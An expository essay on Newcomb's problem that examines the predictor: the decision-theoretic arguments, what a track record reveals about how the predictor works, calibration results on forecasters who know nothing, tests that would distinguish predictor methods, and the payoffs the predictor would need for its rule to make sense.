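# The predictor's side of Newcomb's problem: track record, method and incentives

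## Newcomb's problem and the game theory needed to discuss it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose among options. An agent chooses between two ways of taking money from a pair of boxes. A predictor has already forecast that choice and, depending on the forecast, has either put money in one of the boxes or left that box empty. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about what the agent should do. They have given much less thought to the predictor, which most of them treat as a fixed rule rather than a party with reasons of its own.

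### The boxes and the sums

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the standard version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

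| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 and never published it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

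Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a wider public in his mathematical column in *Scientific American* in July 1973. He received so many letters that he handed the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to Nozick to answer them. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that such a predictor could not exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. Nozick's restatement of the problem in that column includes a condition that many later versions drop. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the choice to a random event, it puts no money in the opaque box, so an agent gains nothing by planning to toss a coin.

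### Two arguments

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. One option dominates another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and the choice can't change that. If the box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick added a variation in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. This seemed to him essentially the same decision, and it makes it hard to maintain that the contents are still undecided when the agent chooses.

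The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's reliability. Let q be the probability that the forecast is right given the choice the agent makes. This is the predictor's conditional accuracy, and for simplicity let it be the same for both choices. An agent who one-boxes finds the million with probability q. An agent who two-boxes finds it only if the predictor has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − q, and collects the visible $1,000 in any case. The expected values, meaning the averages of the possible sums weighted by their probabilities, are then:

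- One-boxing: 1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

The expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing are equal when 2,000,000q = 1,001,000, or q = 0.5005. Above that figure one-boxing has the higher expected value, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At q = 0.99, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The threshold is low because the prizes are very unequal. For a small prize K and a large prize M it equals 1/2 + K/(2M), so raising the sum in the transparent box to $500,000 would raise it to 0.75. Many of Gardner's correspondents did the original calculation and saw no further difficulty. Nozick pointed out that they were treating the value of money to the agent as proportional to its amount, and that the threshold would otherwise differ. The calculation also assumes that the predictor has the same accuracy,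 q, for one-boxers and two-boxers. If the two accuracies differ, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, with the original prizes, when they add up to more than 1.001. The predictor's overall accuracy, the share of all its forecasts that were right, is not enough to determine these two figures.

Nozick's own objection to the calculation uses the example of a man who knows that his father was either S, who carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he is going to die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the ground that choosing scholarship would be a sign that S was his father. The choice gives the man evidence about who his father was but cannot change it. If the same holds for the agent and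 the opaque box, the conditional probabilities in the calculation above are the wrong ones. Nozick sided with dominance for this reason, although he granted that Newcomb's case was less clear than the one about the father, and that anyone who argues from a parallel case should explain why one is clearer than the other.

### Three decision theories

Much of the later literature develops these intuitions into general theories of choice. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. EDT weighs outcomes by their probabilities conditional on the act, as in the calculation with q. In the standard problem, EDT recommends one-boxing, because learning that one is about to one-box makes it very likely that the million is there, which is excellent news.

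Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed the central idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is already full. Since the choice has no influence on the contents, p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. Defenders of CDT know that two-boxers usually leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with a million. Their usual reply is that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would have been rational to cultivate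 a disposition to one-box before the prediction was made.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that the output will be the same wherever that procedure runs. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly, even though neither affects the other. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, the model and the agent are related in the same way, so it makes no sense for the agent to imagine two-boxing while the model one-boxes. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

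That verdict matches EDT's, but the two theories disagree when a correlation does not depend on a model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT permits it because the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision. FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation, and bases its forecast on that.

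None of these theories has won general agreement. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. Another 714 people, who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, are left out of these figures. The philosophers lean the opposite way from Gardner's readers, though neither group is a random sample. Newcomb himself was a one-boxer, and Gregory Benford, a physicist who worked with him, remembered his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

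### Players, payoffs and threats

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argued that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different games in mind. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, and the agent then chooses. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes the forecast, and the agent makes a choice that does not depend on it. Each answer is correct for its own game. Wolpert and Benford proved that the two games cannot be combined, because the agent's freedom in the second conflicts with the predictor's power in the first.

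Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for such differences. The example below, which is not about Newcomb's problem, introduces them. A town has one shop, and a newcomer is thinking of opening a second. The current owner can share the market or start a price war. In each cell of the table, the first number is the newcomer's payoff, a measure of how much the newcomer values that outcome, and the second is the owner's.

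| | Owner shares the market | Owner starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer opens** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Newcomer stays away** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the owner will share, the newcomer's best response is to open, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If the owner will start a price war, the newcomer's best response is to stay away, for a payoff of 0 instead of −1. Once the newcomer has opened, the owner's best response is to share.

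A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Open, share" is one. "Stay away, price war" is another, where "price war" is the owner's plan for what to do if the newcomer opens. Because the newcomer stays away, no price war takes place, and the owner would gain nothing by changing the plan.

That second equilibrium depends on a threat the newcomer has good reason to doubt. A threat is credible if the player who made it would still want to carry it out after the other player had defied it. The owner's threat to fight is not credible, because once the new shop has opened, fighting gives the owner −1 and sharing gives 2. A newcomer who sees this will open, and the owner will share.

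The order of moves matters for the same reason. In a game of commitment, the leader fixes an action first, and the follower sees it and responds. If the newcomer leads, they open a shop and both players get 2. But suppose the owner can lead, say by signing a contract that makes a price war unavoidable if a second shop opens. The newcomer then does best to stay away, and the owner gets 4. The owner gains because the contract removes an option the owner would later have wanted.

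In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the agent's best response whether the box is full or empty, so no Nash equilibrium of the game in the first table has the agent one-boxing, whatever the predictor's payoffs. If the agent were the leader, and the predictor filled the box by its usual rule after seeing the choice, one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so one-boxing would clearly be better. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, held that the problem is equivalent to this open game. Wolpert and Benford agree that expressing one-boxing in conventional terms requires a game in which the agent moves first, but they note that the story rules this out because the predictor acts first. Much of the problem's strangeness comes from the predictor moving first while a good forecast gives it something close to a follower's knowledge.

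### The missing half of the table

Each cell in Newcomb's table has only one number, the agent's payoff, while each cell in the shop example has two. The predictor's rule (fill the box for one-boxers, leave it empty for two-boxers) is part of the story, and writers have imagined very different predictors following it. Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of human psychology, but said the Being might equally be God. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, retells the problem with an evil genius who scanned the agent's brain years ago and may have put a cheque for £1,000,000 in an envelope.

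Gallow treats such alterations as superficial to the question of what the agent should choose, but they change the predictor's incentives. A student testing a theory wants accurate forecasts and might not care which way people choose. An evil genius who cares about her money has no obvious reason to write the cheque, however sure she is of the forecast. The standard story also doesn't mention what it costs to scan a brain or model a person's reasoning, or whether a cheaper method could have produced the same record. Without the predictor's payoff in each cell, we cannot tell whether following the rule is a best response to anything the agent might do.

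## What a strong track record shows about how the predictor works

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows little about the predictor except its track record. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) described a being that has often predicted the agent's choices and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often correctly predicted the choices of other people in the same situation, "many of whom are similar to you". Nozick thought this record enough to make the agent almost certain that its next prediction would be right. He left open how the being makes its predictions, and several different methods could produce the same record.

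### Five methods

- Base rate: the predictor knows what most people choose and forecasts that for everyone.
- Fixed trait: the predictor looks at a gene, say, or a nationality, and forecasts whatever people with that trait usually choose.
- Reading intentions: the predictor detects what the agent currently plans or feels inclined to do.
- Simulation: the predictor runs or reconstructs the agent's decision procedure and sees what comes out.
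- A trick after the choice: the predictor waits until the agent has chosen and then changes what is in the box.

A predictor could be quite accurate using base rates and fixed traits, which are proxies that correlate with people's choices without being part of the reasoning behind them. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem. Stalnaker thought almost everyone would surely take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by forecasting two-boxing every time. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about how people choose, but the method would work in a population like the one he imagined.

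Intentions can change between the prediction and the choice. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to settle on one box while the predictor was gathering data, and hoped to switch to both at the last minute. A predictor that reads only intentions would wrongly predict one box, while one that simulates the agent would predict the switch. Reading the intention very late would also help. Neal rejects a proposal to use brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, because the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

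Some writers also consider a predictor that sees the future. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes Nozick's view that such a predictor would be no more likely to err than a bystander watching the agent choose, and that the puzzle then disappears. Neal rules out this kind of predictor by assumption, and the discussion below does not consider it.

How far a record favours one method over another depends on how probable each method made that record. For two methods A and B, Bayes' rule gives:

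odds of A against B after the record = odds before × P(record given A) / P(record given B)

If two methods would both almost certainly have produced the record, the record barely changes the odds between them. A perfect score is strong evidence against guessing, but it does not help to determine whether the predictor uses a simulation or a trick.

### Overall and conditional accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people have played and 990 took both boxes. A forecaster who always predicts "both" would be right 99% of the time, but all ten one-boxers would find an empty box. Another forecaster could also be right 99% of the time by correctly predicting 981 of the two-boxers and nine of the one-boxers.

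| | Always says "both" | Tells people apart |
|---|---|---|
| Right about two-boxers | 990 of 990 | 981 of 990 |
| Right about one-boxers | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $1,000 | $10,091 |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $0 | $900,000 |

A forecaster who always says "both" is right about 100% of two-boxers and 0% of one-boxers. These accuracies add up to 1, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when the sum exceeds 1.001, so the calculation that usually favours one-boxing favours two-boxing here. An agent who hears only that the predictor is "99% accurate" cannot tell which column applies. Even the impressive column is based on only ten one-boxers.

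Isaac Levi made this point in 1975. As Neal reports, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean high overall accuracy and concluded that the problem has no determinate answer, because the expected values depend on the conditional figures. Neal replies that stipulating the conditional figures directly is natural, since they measure the predictor's skill whatever the mix of players. That fixes the thought experiment, but someone facing an actual predictor would still have to learn the figures.

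*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) describes two other papers from 1975 that raised related doubts. In one, Rapoport used a Bayesian argument to question whether conditional accuracy should be treated as given from outside. In the other, Cargile, like Levi, argued that the probability of a correct forecast must in principle depend on what the agent chooses. Craig also counts Cargile among those who accept dominance reasoning only where the states are both causally and probabilistically independent of the acts. That condition holds for a forecaster who always predicts "both", since the box is empty whatever the agent does, but not for one who can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

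A forecaster who sorts people into groups falls between these extremes. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A forecaster who predicts each group's majority choice correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers, or 87% of people overall. Predicting two-boxing for everyone would be correct 85% of the time. Sorting people into groups therefore adds only two points to overall accuracy, but it raises accuracy for one-boxers from zero to 73.3%.

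Neal wants the two conditional accuracies to be equal, as the usual statement of the problem assumes. The predictor can make both 77% by forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger group, but this lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 77%. A predictor that wanted only to be right as often as possible would never do this, so it would not normally produce the single accuracy figure given in most versions of the problem.

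According to Weber, Schlesinger took the more radical view in 1974 that no amount of inductive evidence can increase the agent's confidence in the predictor. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, restates this position as a reductio. In the reductio, a story that leads to a contradiction must contain something impossible. Placing two boxes before a player is clearly possible, so we should instead reject the belief, drawn from past successes, that the predictor is virtually infallible.

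Craig explains where the contradiction is supposed to come from. A well-wisher who can see into the opaque box will always hope that the agent takes both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. If the well-wisher's advice is always in the agent's best interests, and one-boxing is still the better choice, then it is not in the agent's best interests to do what is in the agent's best interests.

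Denying the predictor's reliability is not the only way to resolve this conflict. A two-boxer can accept the track record and still take the well-wisher's advice, while a one-boxer can answer that the best choice depends on what the agent knows, and that the well-wisher knows more. The argument against reliability would also rule out accuracy that ordinary statistics could achieve. With the standard prizes, the expected-value calculation already contradicts the well-wisher's advice at a conditional accuracy of 51%, and Neal's two groups show that ordinary statistics could do considerably better than that.

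A weaker version of Schlesinger's claim holds up. A record supports the next forecast only if the next agent resembles the earlier ones in whatever way the method relies on. Neal calculates the effect for a predictor that is right 70% of the time and sorts people into two groups of equal size. Suppose an agent knows a private fact about themselves that is true of only a fifth of people, and has no idea how it relates to the choice. On Neal's assumptions, that agent should put the chance of a correct forecast at about 56%.

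### The case for modelling the agent's reasoning

If the predictor wants to be accurate, there is an argument that it should model how the agent reasons:

1. What people choose in Newcomb's problem depends on how they reason about it.
2. The record covers many different people, who reason in different ways.
3. A proxy stops working once people know of it and adjust.
4. So only a model of the agent's reasoning will keep the record up.

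The first premise is plausible, because someone who finds the dominance argument convincing will probably take both boxes. But a predictor can forecast an effect without examining its cause. One of Neal's imagined groups consists of people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Being under 180 cm tall hardly influences anyone's view of the boxes, but it makes a person more likely to be female, and the sexes might choose differently.

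A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal describes, gives an idea of how well a proxy can predict choices. Forty people first played several dozen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They then faced a small Newcomb problem, with 20 points in one box and perhaps 250 in the other. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist, but the participants seem to have believed in it, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.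 Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Still, a predictor may be able to learn a good deal about how a person will choose from a few earlier decisions, without any model of their thinking.

The usual story doesn't establish the second premise, variety. Nozick's being has been right about people who resemble the agent, which helps extend the record to the agent, but we aren't told how much those people differed from one another. A predictor can also choose its players. If it admitted only Neal's larger group and always predicted "both", it would be right 95% of the time, and it could improve its record by turning away doubtful cases or leaving out its failures. A record is evidence of skill only if someone other than the predictor picked the players and counted every round. The players' choices also need to vary, both overall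 and within each group that the predictor might be using.

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal quotes, illustrates the third premise. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that this was the only question and, Neal points out, can tell that such students usually take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty. Members of a group that usually one-boxes could likewise work out that their box is full, and then take both.

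Suppose this happens in Neal's example, and everyone in the smaller group learns the rule and takes both boxes. The predictor is now wrong about all of them, and its overall accuracy drops from 87% to 76%. But if it starts predicting "both" for everyone, it will be right 96% of the time, more often than before anyone learned the rule. It can no longer recognise the remaining one-boxers, but that matters only if it cares about them. The third premise is therefore true of conditional accuracy but can be false of overall accuracy.

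It also assumes that people can find out what the proxy is. A predictor might secretly use gene variants or brain volume. Neal shows that agents who know everything about the method except which group they belong to should still expect the forecast to be right at the usual rate.

Proxies can be very detailed. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million groups, and Neal estimates that a predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the choices in each group. A statistical model that allows the attributes to interact only in pairs needs just 231 parameters. Some attributes, such as whether a person has read Nozick's paper, concern how that person is likely to reason, so there is no sharp line between a fine-grained proxy and a rough model of reasoning. Neal nevertheless argues that nearly perfect prediction is possible only by simulating the agent's thoughts.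 This is convincing for people who deliberate at length after the examination, because a thought that occurs to them late may not show up in any trait the predictor measured earlier.

Still, there are exceptions. A predictor that uses a trick can be perfectly accurate without any model of the player. Perfectly rational players would all make the same choice, as Neal says, so forecasting them would be trivial. In Weber's game-theoretic version, the predictor is always right about an agent who cares only about expected money, because it knows what the agent believes and can work out the equilibrium. It needs no past record and no access to the agent's brain. Working out what a rational player would do is a kind of modelling, but it takes much less computation than simulating a particular person.

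The argument therefore works only if the predictor wants to be right about both one-boxers and two-boxers, faces people who choose differently for reasons that proxies miss, and cannot tamper with the box. A predictor satisfied with high overall accuracy may never need to examine anyone's reasoning.

### Leslie's 20,000 trials

Some records would rule out proxies altogether. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines having faced Newcomb's problem 20,000 times. He decided at the last moment each time, often as randomly as he could, yet the opaque box always held a message from a "Professor Laplace" who had predicted the choice correctly.

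A base rate or a fixed trait could not have produced this record, because either would give the same forecast every time, and one person made both choices many times. Reading intentions does not explain the correct forecasts of last-moment decisions, because the person had not yet formed an intention when the prediction was made. Luck does not explain the record either, because if only 100 of the choices were as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin, the chance of guessing all of them would be less than one in 10^30.

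Leslie's own explanation is that the universe is deterministic and that the professor has an extremely accurate computer model of him, which runs faster than he does. The model has to include the boxes and the rest of his surroundings, since trivial stimuli could affect an attempt to choose at random. Leslie admits that this would be extraordinarily hard. Measuring every detail of a brain would seemingly mean frying it with X-rays. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the positions and momenta of its particles, and in chaotic systems tiny differences soon grow large.

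These difficulties make a trick more credible. A hidden mechanism that emptied the opaque box whenever Leslie opened the other one, and changed the message to match, would explain all 20,000 successes with far less machinery than simulation. The record is almost certain under either explanation, so the agent has to judge between them by how plausible each was to begin with. Beyond a certain point, a better record therefore makes simulation no more likely, and success with truly random choices may even be evidence against it.

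Leslie's case allows for imperfect replicas. He follows David Lewis in observing that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament. Watching how someone similar chooses is a crude simulation, and it could yield forecasts only slightly better than chance. A modest track record is therefore compatible with simulation as well as with a proxy.

### Forecasters who know nothing

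Many forecasters state probabilities instead of a yes or no, and economists and statisticians have studied how easily such forecasters can fake a good record. The usual standard is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days they give an 80% chance, and so on. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) traces the idea to Dawid, who showed that a true expert never fails this test. Foster and Vohra later showed that a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather can always pass it too.

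In some climates this is easy. If it rains every other day, someone who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Foster and Vohra's result is much stronger because it covers every possible sequence of weather, including one that an opponent picks to make the forecasts miscalibrated. An opponent can defeat any forecaster who follows a predictable rule by making it rain after every forecast below 50% and keeping it dry after all the others. The charlatan avoids this by making random forecasts, which *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) identifies as the basic ingredient of the trick.

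In one version of the method, the charlatan keeps a tally for each percentage they might announce, recording whether rain has followed more or less often than announced. If some tally is exactly in balance, the charlatan announces that percentage. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values, say 30% and 31%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher, because it cannot have rained too seldom after 0% or too often after 100%. The charlatan picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the tallies. Whether or not it then rains, the expected damage to one tally almost cancels the expected improvement in the other, and over time the errors become negligible. Ben Recht, in Theory of Computing Report's *Calibrated Games* (2026), describes such methods as bookkeeping and reports that they extend to every standard measure of forecasting skill that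 he and a colleague examined, as long as the forecaster knows the measure in advance.

Even a cleverer test often can't distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarises a 2003 result by Sandroni that shows why. If a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test whatever process generates the data, then a completely uninformed expert can find a random way of forecasting that is also likely to pass, whatever the data turn out to be.

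The reason comes from game theory. The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and nature, which the forecaster wins by passing. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could announce them and pass with, say, 95% probability. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who can randomise does no worse by committing first than by replying to the other side's strategy. So some random forecasting strategy, fixed in advance, must pass with 95% probability whatever nature does.

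*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) calls a test manipulable if a strategic forecaster can pass it without knowledge. Later authors, including Olszewski, Sandroni and Shmaya, showed that all prequential tests, which depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, are manipulable.

These results don't apply to Newcomb's predictor, for two reasons. It makes a definite forecast every time, because it either fills the box or leaves it empty. It is also judged by how often it is right, and an informed expert can fail that test. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will still call only about half the tosses correctly. Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that an expert who honestly reports the true probabilities would probably pass, and a test that demands 95% correct forecasts is not one of them. Recht similarly points out that no method guarantees a low Brier score (the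 average squared gap between forecast and outcome), because an opponent who hears the forecast first can always do the opposite. The agent in Newcomb's problem can't see the forecast, but can get a similar effect by tossing a coin to decide. A predictor with no information about how the coin will land has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

A predictor that knows nothing about individual players can do about as well as always predicting the more common choice. That gives 99% accuracy in the example with 990 two-boxers, and 50% if half the players take one box. High overall accuracy therefore proves little when most players make the same choice. In a long record where both choices are common, high accuracy among both one-boxers and two-boxers is very hard to achieve without information about the players, so it would establish that the predictor has such information,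 though not what kind.

Testers have other ways to catch a charlatan. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* describes a test that works when both sides know that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Feinberg and Stewart proposed testing several forecasters together and checking each one's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group makes. A true expert passes whatever the others do, and *On Comparison Of Experts* reports that an ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert can hope to pass only in a mathematically small set of cases. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, designed so that informed forecasters accept it and charlatans refuse. A tester could likewise ask Newcomb's predictor to bet on its forecasts.

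However, a predictor with payoffs of its own could pass a calibration test while withholding most of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and gains by influencing a decision-maker. If the true chance is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, the expert can announce 50% every day and remain calibrated. In general, such an expert can average true forecasts together but cannot spread them further apart if it is to stay calibrated.

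### Tests that would tell the methods apart

Several methods could produce the same track record, so a tester would have to intervene to tell them apart. The simplest step is to have an outsider write down the forecast and guard the box until the agent has chosen. This rules out tampering with the box, but no other method. Nozick's observer, who watches the open side of the box for a week, would serve the same purpose.

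Next, the tester could have agents toss a coin after the predictor has made its forecast and let the result decide their choice. For this test, the predictor has to drop Nozick's rule about random choices and predict a specific act. The post *How to formalize predictors* and the discussion below it distinguish a mind reader, which knows only that the odds are even, from a predictor that can also calculate how the coin will land. With a guarded box, only the predictor that can calculate the toss will be right more than half the time.

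A randomised trial could distinguish a predictor that uses proxies from one that responds to the agent's thinking. Before the predictor examines the agents, the tester randomly gives each one an essay arguing for one box or for two, without telling the predictor who received which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in genes, nationality and everything else fixed beforehand. Suppose 70% of one group then take one box, compared with 30% of the other. A predictor that relies on fixed traits will forecast the same share of one-boxers in both groups, while one that reads intentions or simulates reasoning will forecast different shares.

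To tell whether a predictor reads agents' intentions or simulates the agents, a tester could show it a new argument, then give every agent that argument after the examination. A predictor that reads intentions will be wrong about the agents who change their minds, but a simulator can include the argument in its model and foresee the change.

| Method | Guarded box | Coin tossed after the forecast | Essays assigned by lot | New argument after the examination |
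|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | No effect | Right half the time | Same forecasts for both groups | Forecasts don't respond |
| Fixed trait | No effect | Right half the time | Same forecasts for both groups | Forecasts don't respond |
| Reading intentions | No effect | Right half the time | Forecasts follow the essays | Misses changes of mind |
| Simulation | No effect | Right half the time, unless the model includes the coin | Forecasts follow the essays | Can foresee changes of mind |
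| Trick after the choice | Fails | Always right if nobody guards the box | Always right if nobody guards the box | Always right if nobody guards the box |

A predictor could pass the essay trial without modelling anyone's reasoning, by asking people what they had read recently and treating the answer as one more trait. The late argument is harder to get around if it is new, because the predictor has no past choices that show its effect.

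All of these tests also depend on the predictor using the same method whether or not anyone is checking. If simulating people takes a lot of computation, a predictor that values its reputation might do it during a trial and go back to base rates afterwards, so the tester would have to hide from it which rounds are tests.

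## What the predictor must want for its rule to make sense

The simplest motive to give the predictor is a wish to be right. Suppose it gets a payoff of 1 when the opaque box matches the agent's choice (full for a one-boxer, empty for a two-boxer) and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the money costs it nothing and that it doesn't mind which way people choose. Each cell of Newcomb's table then has a second number, the predictor's payoff.

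| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

### Two games with the same perfect record

If neither player sees the other's move, the agent two-boxes by dominance, and the predictor's best response is to leave the box empty. That is the only Nash equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. The agent gets $1,000 and the predictor gets a payoff of 1.

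Now suppose the predictor learns the choice before it fills the box, without error and without lowering its own payoff. The agent is then the leader, and the predictor's best response is the rule in Newcomb's story. An agent who expects this response takes only the one box and gets the million, and the predictor again gets 1.

This second game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the predictor plans to leave the box empty whatever happens and the agent therefore takes both boxes. Like the shop owner's price war, the plan is not credible, because if the agent did one-box, sticking to the plan would make the predictor wrong.

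After a thousand rounds of either game, the predictor has a perfect record and 1,000 points. Its wish to be right gives it no reason to prefer one game to the other, although the agents' winnings differ by a factor of a thousand. An observer could tell the games apart only by watching someone make the unusual choice, which is one-boxing when the predictor moves without seeing the choice and two-boxing when it sees the choice first. Both unusual choices lead to an empty box, but only the one-boxer's spoils the predictor's record.

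If a blind predictor fills the box with probability f, it is right about one-boxers with probability f and about two-boxers with probability 1 − f. Its two accuracies therefore always add up to 1, just below the 1.001 at which one-boxing breaks even. A predictor that is 99% accurate about both kinds of player has accuracies that add up to 1.98, so it cannot be playing the blind game.

### Early game-theoretic treatments

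In 1972 Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued for one-boxing by treating the predictor as a player that tries to maximise its chance of being correct. Weber reports that they thought dominance reasoning loses its appeal when the agent's acts affect the state of the world. He objects that they took the chance of a correct forecast as given, which generally conflicts with the equilibrium they propose. In a game, accuracy results from both players' strategies, so nobody can fix it before finding the equilibrium.

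*Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a Newcomb problem made symmetrical. The resemblance is easiest to see in the version from *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979), where each of two prisoners can take $1,000 by betraying the other. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for it, but the partner receives a million dollars in an opaque box. Betrayal is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the partner does, yet both prisoners are far better off if both decline than if both betray.

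Brams proposed to resolve the prisoner's dilemma by making one player a leader and the other a follower, and assuming that their choices are predictable. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and a lone betrayer gets 3 while the victim gets 0. If the follower predicts the leader's choice correctly with probability q and copies the predicted choice, the leader expects 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from betraying. Cooperating is better for the leader when q is above 0.75.

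The follower, however, has to want to match the other player's move. A follower who foresees cooperation gets 3 by betraying and only 2 by cooperating, so in a single round matching is not a best response. A Newcomb predictor that wants to be right has no such incentive to deviate. The two problems have similar tables, and this large difference between them comes entirely from the second player's payoffs.

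In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) accordingly held that only some versions qualify. In those versions, two-boxing and an empty box form an equilibrium, but the agent and the predictor would both prefer one-boxing and a full box. The game in the table above is not one of them, since the predictor gets 1 in both outcomes. Suppose instead that it gets 2 for correctly predicting one-boxing, 1 for correctly predicting two-boxing and 0 for a mistake. The blind game still ends in two-boxing, but both players would gain by switching to the game in which the predictor learns the choice. This predictor has a reason to find out what the agent will do, and to make sure the agent knows it will.

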